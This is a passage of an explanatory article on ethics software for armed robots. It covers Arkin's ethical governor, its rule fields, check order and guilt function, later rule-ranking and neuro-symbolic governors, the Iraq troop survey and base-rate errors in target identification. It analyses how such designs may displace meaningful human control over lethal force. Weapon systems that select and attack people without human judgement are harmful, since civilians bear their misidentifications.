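# Ethical reasoning software in military robots and human control over lethal force

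## Background: self-targeting weapons, the law of war and human control

An ethics module is software, in a weapon or beside it, that checks proposed uses of force against encoded legal or moral rules. Researchers have proposed such software for armed robots since the 2000s. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an early version called the ethical governor. It sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and can block an attack. Supporters expect robots with such software to follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Critics doubt that software can make the judgements this law requires, and they fear that it will help armed forces remove people from decisions to kill.

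### Autonomous weapons, drones and software that recommends targets

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) list several kinds that already exist: air-defence systems such as Phalanx and Iron Dome; devices that intercept rockets fired at armoured vehicles; robotic sentries for the border between the two Koreas; and loitering munitions, which circle over an assigned area and dive on a target when they find one.

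Governments have not agreed on what "autonomous weapon" means. The United States has used roughly the definition above since 2012, and the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar one in 2021. The international relations scholar Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, told a parliamentary committee that the British government used a far stricter one. It required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action without human oversight. Hardly any machine now in service would qualify. A ministry that uses this definition can promise never to build autonomous weapons and leave anti-missile guns and loitering munitions out of the discussion.

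A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, though news reports often confuse the two. The Predator may fly long distances with nobody on board, but a crew on the ground decides when it fires. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes drones as having fairly little automation and a person in control of the weapons at all times.

Software that recommends targets falls between the drone and the autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a leading critic of autonomous weapons. On the first level, a person finds the target and starts the attack. On the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. On the third, the program picks the target and a person must approve it. On the fourth and fifth, the weapon attacks by itself, but on the fourth a supervisor can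 abort the attack, while on the fifth nobody is involved after activation. Only these last two levels are autonomous weapons under the American definition. The third can come uncomfortably close to them, because a person who approves whatever the program proposes adds little control. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the legal control of weapons, insists in a 2015 briefing that human control must amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

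### Four rules for an attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. An ethics module for a weapon has to deal with at least four of its rules.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Suppose a patrol sees a man crossing a field at dusk with a rifle on his shoulder. He could be an insurgent on his way to an ambush or a farmer guarding sheep, and the patrol may shoot him only if he is an insurgent. Enemark uses the example of a rifle to show that a machine's sensors can detect an object of the right size and shape without the machine judging who carries it or why.

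The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. A mortar on the roof of a block of flats is a military objective, so the rule of distinction alone would permit a strike. But if the only bomb available would bring down the building with sixty residents inside, the commander has to weigh their lives against the advantage of destroying one mortar, and should call off the strike. If the target were an enemy headquarters and only two people were in the flats, competent officers may well disagree about whether to strike. Enemark doubts that arithmetic can settle such cases, because the value of a human life and that of a military objective can't be measured in the same unit.

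Attackers must also take precautions to keep civilian harm low, even when the target is lawful and the expected harm is not excessive. A pilot ordered to destroy a bridge can wait until the market traffic has gone, ask for a smaller bomb, and look again before releasing it. If a bus drives onto the bridge, the pilot may have to call off the attack.

The law of war protects a person who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, from attack. Suppose a machine-gunner fires on a squad until a bullet shatters his arm and he slumps beside his gun, no longer resisting. The squad could lawfully have killed him a few seconds earlier but may not do so now, although he wears the same uniform and is in the same place.

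Soldiers also follow rules of engagement, their military's orders on when they may or must use force. These may be stricter than the law, and they change from one operation to the next.

In a 2011 doctrine note, the British Ministry of Defence considered whether a machine could apply the law of war. It imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. It expected machines to have particular trouble with distinction and proportionality, but judged that such an attack would be entirely legal if someone could show that the controlling system assessed the legal principles appropriately and satisfied the rules of engagement. On that view, a good enough ethics module could make the legal assessment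 in place of a human supervisor.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which gave the debate its central phrase, "meaningful human control", quotes the doctrine note and calls its idea of the law naive. The organisation argues that nobody can explain exactly when an attack becomes disproportionate, so someone has to make a moral judgement, and states and lawyers disagree even about which harms and benefits to weigh. It also argues that the rules draw their force from people who could break them but choose to comply. A machine that follows its program makes no such choice, and nobody would want to field one that was free to choose otherwise. Because this argument is about what law is, it would stand even if software made fewer mistakes than soldiers, but it will not persuade anyone who judges a weapon by the number of civilians it kills.

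Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough understanding of and influence over an attack for it to count as their decision. Horowitz and Scharre trace the phrase to the 2013 paper, where Article 36 set out three minimum requirements:

- **Information:** the operator (the person who activates or supervises the weapon during a mission) and the planners know the target area, the reason why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the likely effects of the weapon in that place.
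- **Action:** a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Article 36 asked for this control over each individual attack. An attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon goes on to further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Others soon dropped the reference to individual attacks. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) noted that some had begun to speak of control over weapon systems, or over their critical functions, and asked users of the phrase to say which they meant. The difference matters in practice because a commander may have a weapon well under control as a piece of equipment without knowing anything about the particular truck it is about to hit.

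Horowitz and Scharre also found two opinions on what the demand for human control adds to existing law. Some people treat human control as a principle for designing and using weapons that helps commanders comply with the law. Others see it as a separate requirement that a weapon could fail even if all its attacks were lawful. An ethics module that worked perfectly might satisfy the first group, but it could not by itself satisfy the second, who want a person to make the decision however well the software would have made it.

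People can control a weapon during design, mission planning and the attack itself. During design, engineers choose the sensors and the kinds of target, write the limits into the software, and test the result. Horowitz and Scharre consider design, testing and operator training an essential part of control. During mission planning, commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what. During the attack, an operator can approve a target, stop an engagement, or do nothing.

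The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, shows that it can matter a great deal when people exercise control over a weapon. It homes in on enemy radar signals, and its search is limited in time and area. Once in the air, it needs no communication link to find a radar, dive and explode. People therefore exercise control during design and planning but may have none during the attack. Enemark notes that if a repair crew or a family of refugees comes near the radar before the Harpy strikes, it apparently cannot switch itself off, and people cannot count on being able to switch it off remotely. Air-defence systems such as Phalanx also fire by themselves, but they fire at incoming projectiles in a predictable setting, and a person on watch can shut them down.

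An operator can be present during an attack without seeing the target. The operator's knowledge and time to act on it matter more than direct sight. Horowitz and Scharre, for example, regard a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as in meaningful control, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers and may have only seconds to decide.

People encode the law of war in an ethics module when they design it, and may add the rules of engagement when they plan an attack. The software applies both during the attack, possibly without contact with an operator. Whether the attack still counts as a human decision is one of the main points in dispute.

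### Arkin's thesis and the survey of troops in Iraq

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin starts from the attack itself, because he thinks that is where people fail. He assumes that wars will continue and that autonomous robots will fight in them. He is convinced that these robots can behave more ethically than human soldiers can, though not perfectly, and that fewer civilians will die if they do.

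Arkin's chief reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to be sure about an approaching car may be killed, but a commander can sacrifice a machine, so it can hold its fire when the identification is doubtful. Engineers can also build it without the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes. Arkin adds that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Analysts partly blame this for the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors and to combine more information faster than a person can. A robot in a mixed team could monitor the soldiers and report their offences, and its presence alone might restrain them.

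These reasons differ in strength. A machine lacks one motive for firing too early because engineers build it without fear. But it must still tell a farmer from an insurgent, and Arkin's claim that it will be able to is a forecast. He lists recognizing combatants and translating law into usable code among the "daunting problems" that remain, and calls his work very preliminary. Sharkey saw nothing in the foreseeable development of robotics to support the forecast.

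For the human side of the comparison Arkin leans above all on a survey by the Mental Health Advisory Team (2006), a group that the US Army Surgeon General's office sent to Iraq at the request of the commanding general there. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006, and its purpose was to assess the mental health of the troops and the care they received. Questions about ethics were new. Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, explains that leaders in Iraq wanted them in order to improve training. The answers came from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, as the Sun Journal reported. Arkin reproduces these figures among others:

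| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

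About 10% of respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture in some circumstances. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment, which fits Arkin's argument about emotion.

These figures are less certain than they appear. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives results for the same 1,320 soldiers. Only 44% of them said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's list implies 55%. In the same table, 13% of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily, which is more than Arkin's total for all mistreatment. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases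 Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with either the 13% or Arkin's total.

Self-reports have limits too, because soldiers may hide misconduct for fear of punishment, and the respondents decided for themselves which blows were "necessary". Anonymity probably made them franker, and the 2007 round, with 2,195 soldiers, produced similar rates. The survey is therefore decent evidence that misconduct towards civilians was common and that many troops would have kept quiet about it. It is much weaker evidence about unlawful shooting, because the conduct that Warner and colleagues tabulate consists of insults, blows, damage to property and loose treatment of the rules of engagement. Killing appears only in the soldiers' answers about whether they would report it. An ethics module that vetoes attacks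 would prevent few of the acts that the troops confessed to, and the survey gives no rate of unlawful attacks to compare with a robot's.

Enemark has a point when he complains that supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with the human record and forget that people can improve. Warner and colleagues studied one brigade in Iraq whose leaders discussed film scenes with their troops for 60 to 90 minutes. Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers sampled reported needless damage to property, compared with 5.0% of a new sample about three months afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Reports of hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, though chance could explain that drop. The study had no randomised control group, so something other than the training may have contributed to these changes.

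Arkin's thesis concerns the weapon's conduct, but a full judgement of ethics modules has to answer three separate questions. Does the module improve the weapon's conduct, compared with the same weapon without it and with trained soldiers in the same situation? Does it lead the officials and commanders who approve the weapon to trust it more than the tests justify? Does it carry out human decisions during the attack, or replace them? A module can do well on one question and badly on another. It might prevent some unlawful attacks, yet a ministry might rely on it to justify sending the weapon into a city where it should never have been used. Another module might apply its rules exactly in a situation its designers did not foresee, while the operator who could have recognised the difference has no way to intervene.

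## How a rule-based module permits or blocks an attack

Arkin proposed the ethical governor to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. The first year covered a survey of opinion about lethal robots, the second the design, and the third a prototype, which Arkin built with two of his students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan.

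Ronald Arkin named his "ethical governor" after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe bounds. The software does a similar job for a weapon by permitting or blocking attacks that another program proposes. It does not look for enemies and cannot propose an attack itself.

### Turning sensor data into statements

The robot's controller uses sensor readings to propose actions such as following a route, circling a vehicle or releasing a bomb. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, write ρ for the proposed action and call the governor, the module that checks it, a "bolt-on component". If ρ is lethal, the governor must establish whether it satisfies the rules. The governor permits ρ if it does, and otherwise replaces it with ø, which means no action, or with an alternative that the rules allow. Engineers decide what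 the controller proposes, so how much the governor has to do depends on how carefully they designed the controller.

The governor cannot apply a rule about hospitals directly to pixels, so a part called the evidence generator translates the situation into short logical statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted area or that it is close to a medical facility. The evidence generator uses the sensor data, the proposed action, the mission's geographical limits and any outside intelligence. It puts the statements on a shared list, the "blackboard", where the part that checks the rules can read them. The governor makes a new list for every proposed action.

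Many people have already made decisions by this point. Planners have drawn the "kill zones", the areas where the robot may attack. Somebody has marked the hospital on the map, and an analyst may have supplied a report about who uses the road. Whoever prepared the mission has also set the level of certainty required to identify a target. If one of them makes a mistake, the governor will apply its rules correctly to false information.

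### What a rule contains

Each rule is a record with seven fields. Arkin and his colleagues published one complete enough to follow, a rule that protects cultural sites:

| Field | What it holds | The published example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
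| Short description | A label for people to read | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The text of the law or order | A ban on attacking cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Classification | A category that fixes the order of checking | Left blank |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | The target is identified AND the target is near a cultural landmark |

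The software tests only the logical form. The descriptions are there so that an operator can find out why the governor stopped an attack.

In this example, the text and the logical form do not mean the same thing. The text forbids attacks on cultural property, but the condition covers any identified target near such property, so it also protects enemy soldiers standing beside a mosque. The formula also has no term for the rule that a religious building can lose its protection under the law of war if the enemy fires from it. A programmer made these choices, and decided how many metres count as "near", while turning the law into code. A commander who reads only the description would not learn of them.

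The governor keeps its rules in two stores. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which changes slowly, and the design requires two-key permission to change it. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Prohibitions may come from either store, but obligations, which require the robot to attack, come only from the rules of engagement. So the module lets a weapon fire only because someone in the chain of command has ordered that kind of attack.

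### The order of the checks

Arkin and colleagues print the whole algorithm, and it is short enough to give in words:

1. The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. All three conditions depend on people.
2. The governor checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, the robot may not fire, though it may move to get a better look.
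3. The governor fetches the active prohibitions and tests their conditions against the blackboard. If any condition is true, the attack stops here.
4. It then tests the active obligations. At least one must be true, or the attack stops.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that will destroy the target with acceptable civilian harm. If it finds none, the attack stops.
6. The robot attacks.

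As a single condition, with F for the prohibitions and O for the obligations, this becomes:

fire only if authorised AND identified AND NOT (F1 OR F2 OR …) AND (O1 OR O2 OR …) AND harm acceptable

When the governor blocks an attack, a gateway called the lethality permitter turns the command into a harmless one. The governor also reports which rule blocked the attack to the human commander and to the robot's planning software, which can look for another course of action. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm reclassifies that person as hors de combat and the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. This works only if the robot's sensors detect the surrender or wound.

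Prohibitions always override obligations. An order to attack convoys can never outweigh the ban on attacking hospitals, however important the convoy is. This is a merit of the design, because contradictions have caused problems in other logical systems. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, traces rule-based governors back to a 2006 logic program by Bringsjord and colleagues, who found that even simple contradictions made the program's behaviour hard to guarantee. Arkin avoids this problem when a ban conflicts with an order by fixing in advance which one prevails.

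If a planner forgets to include an obligation, the weapon does not fire, which may lose a battle but kills no civilians. An attack that a programmer forgot to prohibit, however, will pass step 3. Nallur objects to rule-based systems in general because designers must choose the rules beforehand, so the machine copes badly with situations they did not foresee. Step 4 of Arkin's governor partly addresses this by blocking any kind of attack that nobody ordered. But orders tend to be broad, and one such as "Attack enemy convoys" covers many situations that its author never pictured.

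Rules of engagement often say that soldiers *may* fire and leave the decision to them. Under step 4, the governor has no such category and suppresses any attack that is lawful but not obligatory. A commander who wants the robot to be able to attack convoys therefore has to write that it *must* attack them, and the prototype contained such a rule. Once the rule is active and the controller proposes an attack, the algorithm has no step for sparing a lawful target. A soldier who comes across an enemy squad bathing in a river may shoot or let them live. With the governor, the person who wrote the obligation has already made that decision, perhaps days earlier and without having seen the squad.

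One can defend including obligations to attack in the module. Armies do not usually want individual machines to exercise discretion, and a court could identify the author of a written obligation. But an ethics module of this kind contains orders to kill as well as vetoes, and a weapons inspector who read only the list of prohibitions would miss those orders.

### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin's group tested the prototype in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulator for robot missions. In the scenario they describe most fully, an unmanned aircraft flies a fixed route. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The researchers rated the military importance of these targets as low. The first zone contains a cemetery, where the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral. The group based the episode loosely on a real event.

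The controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator records that the target is in a kill zone, that the aircraft has identified it, that it is a group of soldiers and that it is near a cultural landmark. The governor fetches the active rules and checks the prohibitions first. One forbids attacks outside the mission area, but it does not apply because the soldiers are inside. Another protects hospitals, but the only hospital on the map is in the other zone. The rule on cultural sites does apply, because its two conditions are that the aircraft has identified the target and that the target is near a landmark. The governor stops the attack without testing any obligations or looking for a suitable weapon. It reports which rule applied, and the aircraft returns to its route.

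The module blocked the attack on the funeral without an operator having to intervene, but this result depended on several human choices. Someone drew the kill zone around a cemetery, and someone else decided that a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, although the rule's text mentions buildings and monuments. The researchers wrote the proximity condition and left it active.

The blackboard contains no statement about a funeral. The rule protects a place, so it covers the mourners only while they are there. The governor rebuilds its evidence for each proposal, so the statement about the landmark would disappear once they had walked far enough down the road. If they were still in the kill zone, and a rule required attacks on groups of soldiers, the same algorithm would let the aircraft fire as long as the estimated civilian harm was low. An officer watching the screen might have held back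 for reasons that would still apply on the road, such as the families walking with the coffin or what the village would think of the attackers. Programmers could add a rule about funerals, but they would then need a sensor that can recognise one.

The demonstration is weak evidence for Arkin's larger claim. The researchers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have something to stop. Improving on an aircraft without the governor was therefore easy, since no air force would want one that bombs every enemy it recognises. In the other scenario they reported in detail, the governor permitted an attack on a convoy near a hospital after selecting where to release the bomb. No human crew flew the same missions, so the results don't show whether the governor would do better than soldiers.

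*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) points out that the case studies also assumed accurate identification and supplied the necessary information as part of the scenario. The prototype shows that people can write a few rules of war as logical conditions, and that a program can apply them correctly to true statements and report which rule decided the matter. That is useful, but it is the easier part of the problem. According to *Communications of the ACM*, it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

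### Arkin's other parts: a restrained controller and a measure of guilt

The governor acts after the controller has proposed an attack. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, describes it as one of four parts. Another part, ethical behavioural control, would build the same limits into the controller so that it would not propose an unlawful attack. The governor would then serve as a second check. The report describes prototypes of the governor, a guilt function and an adviser that tells operators what they are taking responsibility for, but it lists no prototype of ethical behavioural control.

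The guilt function, which Arkin also calls the ethical adaptor, deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. "Guilt" here is a number that rises during a mission, and Arkin and colleagues explain that the robot feels nothing. The number can rise because an operator criticises the robot or because a strike did more damage than the governor had predicted. As it passes certain limits, the function switches off weapons.

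After each strike, the robot estimates the damage using its sensors and reports from people on the ground. It multiplies each kind of harm by a weight, adds the results and scales the total down if the mission is important. In the published example, a simulated unmanned rotorcraft drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties or serious damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that two noncombatants have died, and the robot detects a badly damaged civilian building.

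| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount in the example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite | 0 | 0 |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The amounts in the last two rows measure the error in the forecast, which here is one level. The total is 77, which the robot multiplies by 0.75 for a mission of medium importance to get 57.75. That exceeds the limit for the most destructive class of weapon, so the robot loses the use of its guided bombs. It continues with missiles, causes more civilian casualties than expected in the second kill zone, and reaches the maximum of 100. All its weapons then shut down until it returns for a review, unless the operator overrides the restriction. It can still fly reconnaissance.

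The researchers call all these numbers arbitrary placeholders, so it is fairer to judge the design by the structure of the sum. Nearly all the guilt in the example comes from the gap between predicted and actual harm, and very little from the deaths themselves. If the governor had predicted the same two deaths and the same damage, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the strike would have scored 0.75 × 2, or 1.5. The function mainly detects poor forecasts. This makes legal sense because the rule of proportionality concerns expected harm, and a robot that has just misjudged the effects of a large bomb is poorly suited to drop another. But a robot that accurately predicted many deaths could go on causing them with hardly any change in its guilt.

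The weights also contain the designers' moral judgements. One friendly casualty shuts down every weapon at once, while a dead noncombatant whom the forecast allowed for adds one point before scaling. On a high-importance mission the multiplier falls to 0.5, so the robot may cause about twice as much unexpected harm before it loses a weapon as it could on a low-importance mission. Someone would have to choose real values before deployment. The mechanism also works only if somebody counts the dead. In the example, troops happened to be close enough to do this, but after a strike in a remote valley the robot would have only its own sensors, which had already missed the example's two victims. The design also includes a post-mission review that could turn the causes of the guilt into new prohibitions, but the group had not built that part.

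### Designs that rank options instead of forbidding them

Later researchers mostly kept the separate layer that checks a robot's planned actions, but used it for purposes other than weapons. Arkin helped adapt the governor to conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so carers miss cues and their relationship suffers. According to Dennis and Fisher, this version monitors the conversation for signs such as raised voices and responds with a remark or a gesture. Like the original, it has rules and an evidence stage, but it is designed to act when something goes wrong, whereas the military version can only prevent an action.

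One weapon design followed, from Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, who objected that Arkin's governor cannot learn, depends on people to adjust it and might block many legitimate attacks. He proposed a "safety switch" that encodes a target's features and unlocks the weapon only if the code matches one of a set of rules. One rule would let the weapon attack a target that it had learned from observation to classify as hostile. The paper sets out a protocol and is weak evidence that such a switch would work. Relying on human adjustment can also be an advantage, because people who have to change the rules themselves at least know what the rules are. A weapon that learned new grounds for attack in the field would soon stop carrying out decisions that anyone had made.

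ETHAN, a more developed alternative, is a program for unmanned aircraft that Dennis, Fisher and others built around a "rational agent", a logic program that works with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In an emergency, a planning system gives the agent several plans, each labelled with the principles it would violate. One plan might break the Rules of the Air, while another might end in a collision with people. The agent ranks the plans by an ethical policy for that context and picks the least bad. People write the policy, and in the case study they also ensured that the plans were labelled correctly. The tests covered collisions and air traffic and involved no weapons.

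Arkin's governor rejects any action that breaks a rule, whereas ETHAN accepts a violation if every other plan is worse. They differ because their tasks differ. An aircraft with a failing engine will come down somewhere, so a program that vetoed every bad landing site would be useless. An armed drone can nearly always fly on without firing, so a veto suits it well. A veto suits an air-defence gun less well, because holding fire lets the rocket through. An ethics module for such a gun would, like ETHAN, have to choose between options that all break a rule, and someone would have to specify which deaths are worse than others.

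Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory started from the harm that doing nothing can cause. Their "consequence engine" simulates what will happen next, including what nearby people will do, and scores each option by how close it leaves people and the robot to danger. A robot may then abandon its task to intercept someone about to walk into a hazard. They tried this on small e-puck robots and humanoid Nao robots. The scores need careful programming. Nallur warns that in a Nao experiment built on Asimov's laws of robotics, even a small error in the code could have reversed the robot's priorities.

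### The governors of 2026

Researchers often describe their recent designs as neuro-symbolic, meaning they combine explicit rules or logic with neural networks trained on data. The designs described here have not been tested with weapons either.

The GRACE architecture is closest to Arkin's in layout. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides a system into a moral module that determines which kinds of action are permissible, a decision module that picks the most effective action among them, and a guard that blocks anything else. The main novelty is that the rules come from a "moral advisor", either a single overseer or a committee, who reviews what the system did and, if the action was wrong, explains why and says what kind of action it should have taken. The moral module adds the reason to its logic and applies it to similar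 cases.

This would help with the mourners on the road, because an overseer could object to attacking a funeral even if nobody had thought of funerals beforehand. Jahn and colleagues borrow a relevant point from the philosopher Donald Davidson: one movement can be described as "moving one's finger", "pulling the trigger" or "committing murder", and moral reasons apply to the later descriptions. Software must still work out which description is true. It also needs cases to learn from. A therapy assistant, the researchers' example, may remain usable despite a few poor answers while it learns. With a weapon, the overseer's first comment might come after the strike, unless the armed force could stage the relevant mistakes in simulation. Early implementations exist for language models and for systems that learn by trial and error, but the researchers leave a full empirical test to future work.

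Another design gives up written prohibitions almost entirely. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It reads a description of a robot arm's next task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

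risk = 0.6 × probability of "unsafe" + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

If the risk score is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position. This comparison is the only rule left in the published algorithm. People influence the decision by labelling the training examples and choosing the weights and the threshold. The formula is odd because, with two possible answers, the variance is greatest when the model is confident, so both uncertainty and confidence raise the score.

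The model correctly classified about 73% of the examples held back from training. It passed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases as acceptable, nearly a third, and did worse on new examples as training went on, which suggests it was memorising. That many misses is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the governor as a cautious filter. They tested it on written descriptions of tasks for a simulated arm, so these figures leave out the errors that cameras would add. A learned score also loses the best feature of Arkin's design, whose governor could report that it stopped an attack because of a cemetery. A commander cannot check a score of 0.58 against the law.

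*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) describes a softer alternative to a veto. The module looks for an action close to the one the controller proposed, but penalizes each norm violation in proportion to its size. It also keeps a running total of violations, which the researchers call "mechanical guilt". In a simulation with four agents crossing a shared space, the full version reduced near-collisions from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The researchers have not yet compared it with ethical governors.

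Small corrections make good sense for steering. But a program that only penalizes breaking a norm will break it whenever obeying would take the action too far from the controller's proposal. People determine how far is too far when they choose the strength of the correction. Arkin's governor, by contrast, blocks an attack on a hospital however strong the military purpose, as long as the hospital is on the map.

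## What the weapon must recognise before the rules can work

In Arkin's cemetery scenario, the researchers supplied the fact that the people on the ground were enemy soldiers. In a war, the robot would have to work this out from its sensors, and it might mistake a group of villagers on a road for soldiers.

### A class, a certainty value and a threshold

Arkin's design relies on the robot's perception software to assign every object that might matter a class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a value λ for the certainty of that classification. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. Suppose the software labels a man a combatant with a certainty of 0.93. The governor treats him as identified if τ is 0.90, but if τ is 0.95 it does not, and the robot may not fire at him.

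Once the man has passed as an identified target, the prototype's rules use only that label and treat him exactly like a tank identified with a certainty of 0.999. If the software has mislabelled a shepherd as a combatant, it can also underestimate civilian harm, because it no longer counts him among the civilians the attack might kill.

Arkin and his colleagues did not build the perception software. Their research makes the "major assumption" that accurate discrimination is possible despite the fog of war, although they believe that engineers will eventually achieve this. They also did not settle how the robot would combine its own readings with outside intelligence.

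Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes autonomous weapons in general, which find targets by using software to compare sensor data with target profiles that people encoded in advance. People therefore decide what the weapon will treat as a combatant when they choose the classes, label the training pictures and set the threshold, but none of them has seen the person the weapon will encounter in the field.

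### A thousand people, twenty of them combatants

A 95% threshold or accuracy can be less strict than it sounds, depending on who is in front of the camera, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a robot patrols a town and sees 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants. Its software recognises 95% of the combatants and mistakes 5% of the civilians for combatants. It therefore identifies 19 combatants correctly and misidentifies 49 civilians. Of the 68 people it clears for attack, only 19, or 28%, are combatants. Most are civilians, even though the software classifies 95% of each group correctly, because civilians greatly outnumber combatants in the town.

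In general, if b is the share of combatants in the crowd, r the share of combatants that the software recognises and f the share of civilians that it misclassifies, then:

share of combatants among those cleared = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

If better software misclassified only 1% of the civilians, it would classify about 10 of them as combatants, along with the 19 actual combatants. Combatants' share of that group would rise to about 66%. For the share to reach 95%, the software could misclassify only about one of the 980 civilians.

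Commanders can't order better software in the middle of a war, but they can raise the threshold. The last row of the table shows what this might do:

| Invented setting | Combatants cleared | Civilians cleared | Combatants among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises 95% of combatants, misclassifies 5% of civilians | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 28% |
| Better software: 95% and 1% | 19 of 20 | about 10 of 980 | 66% |
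| Original software, much higher threshold: 60% and 0.1% | 12 of 20 | about 1 of 980 | 92% |

The higher threshold prevents about 48 civilians from being misidentified but lets 8 combatants go. The officer who chooses τ has to judge before the mission whether that trade-off is acceptable, which depends on what those 8 would do next. If the software is bad at separating civilians from combatants, it may have no setting as good as the one in the last row.

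The same software would look excellent in a trench system where 900 of 1,000 people are combatants. At the original error rates, it would correctly identify 855 combatants and mistake 5 other people for combatants, so more than 99% of its combatant identifications would be correct. A ministry that tested the weapon only there would learn little about how it would perform in the town. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* complains that critics of these weapons treat reliability as a simple measure that anyone can easily derive. The complaint is fair and applies equally to a manufacturer who advertises 95% accuracy.

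Each time a robot looks again at someone it is unsure about, it has another chance to misclassify a civilian. If it made independent errors 5% of the time and fired as soon as one look passed the threshold, a civilian it looked at ten times would have about a 40% chance of being fired on (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The true figure would be lower because real errors are not independent. A spade that resembles a rifle will probably still resemble one a minute later. Engineers could also reduce the risk by requiring several looks to agree, but they would have to add that requirement deliberately, because a threshold for a single look does not limit the total risk over an afternoon.

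A certainty value λ of 0.95 is a true probability only if 95% of the objects that receive it belong to the class. Engineers can check this on test pictures, but the result holds only for the mixture of people in those pictures. Suppose half of them show combatants, and the software is right 95% of the time when it reports 0.95. In the invented town, where one person in fifty is a combatant, the same value would be right only 28% of the time, even if everybody looked just like the people in the test. If an officer set τ at 0.95 there, nearly three in four of the people who only just reached the threshold would be civilians, though he might believe that he had limited mistakes to one in twenty.

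He would have trouble noticing this from the software's output. Spiegel (2024) points out in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that ethical decisions often depend on how a system classifies an object, and that people find it increasingly hard to understand how deep-learning software reached its classification.

### Sharkey's objection

All this assumes that a good enough camera could detect whether someone is a combatant. Noel Sharkey disputes that. He argued in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) that robots cannot tell combatants from noncombatants, and in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) he names three things they lack.

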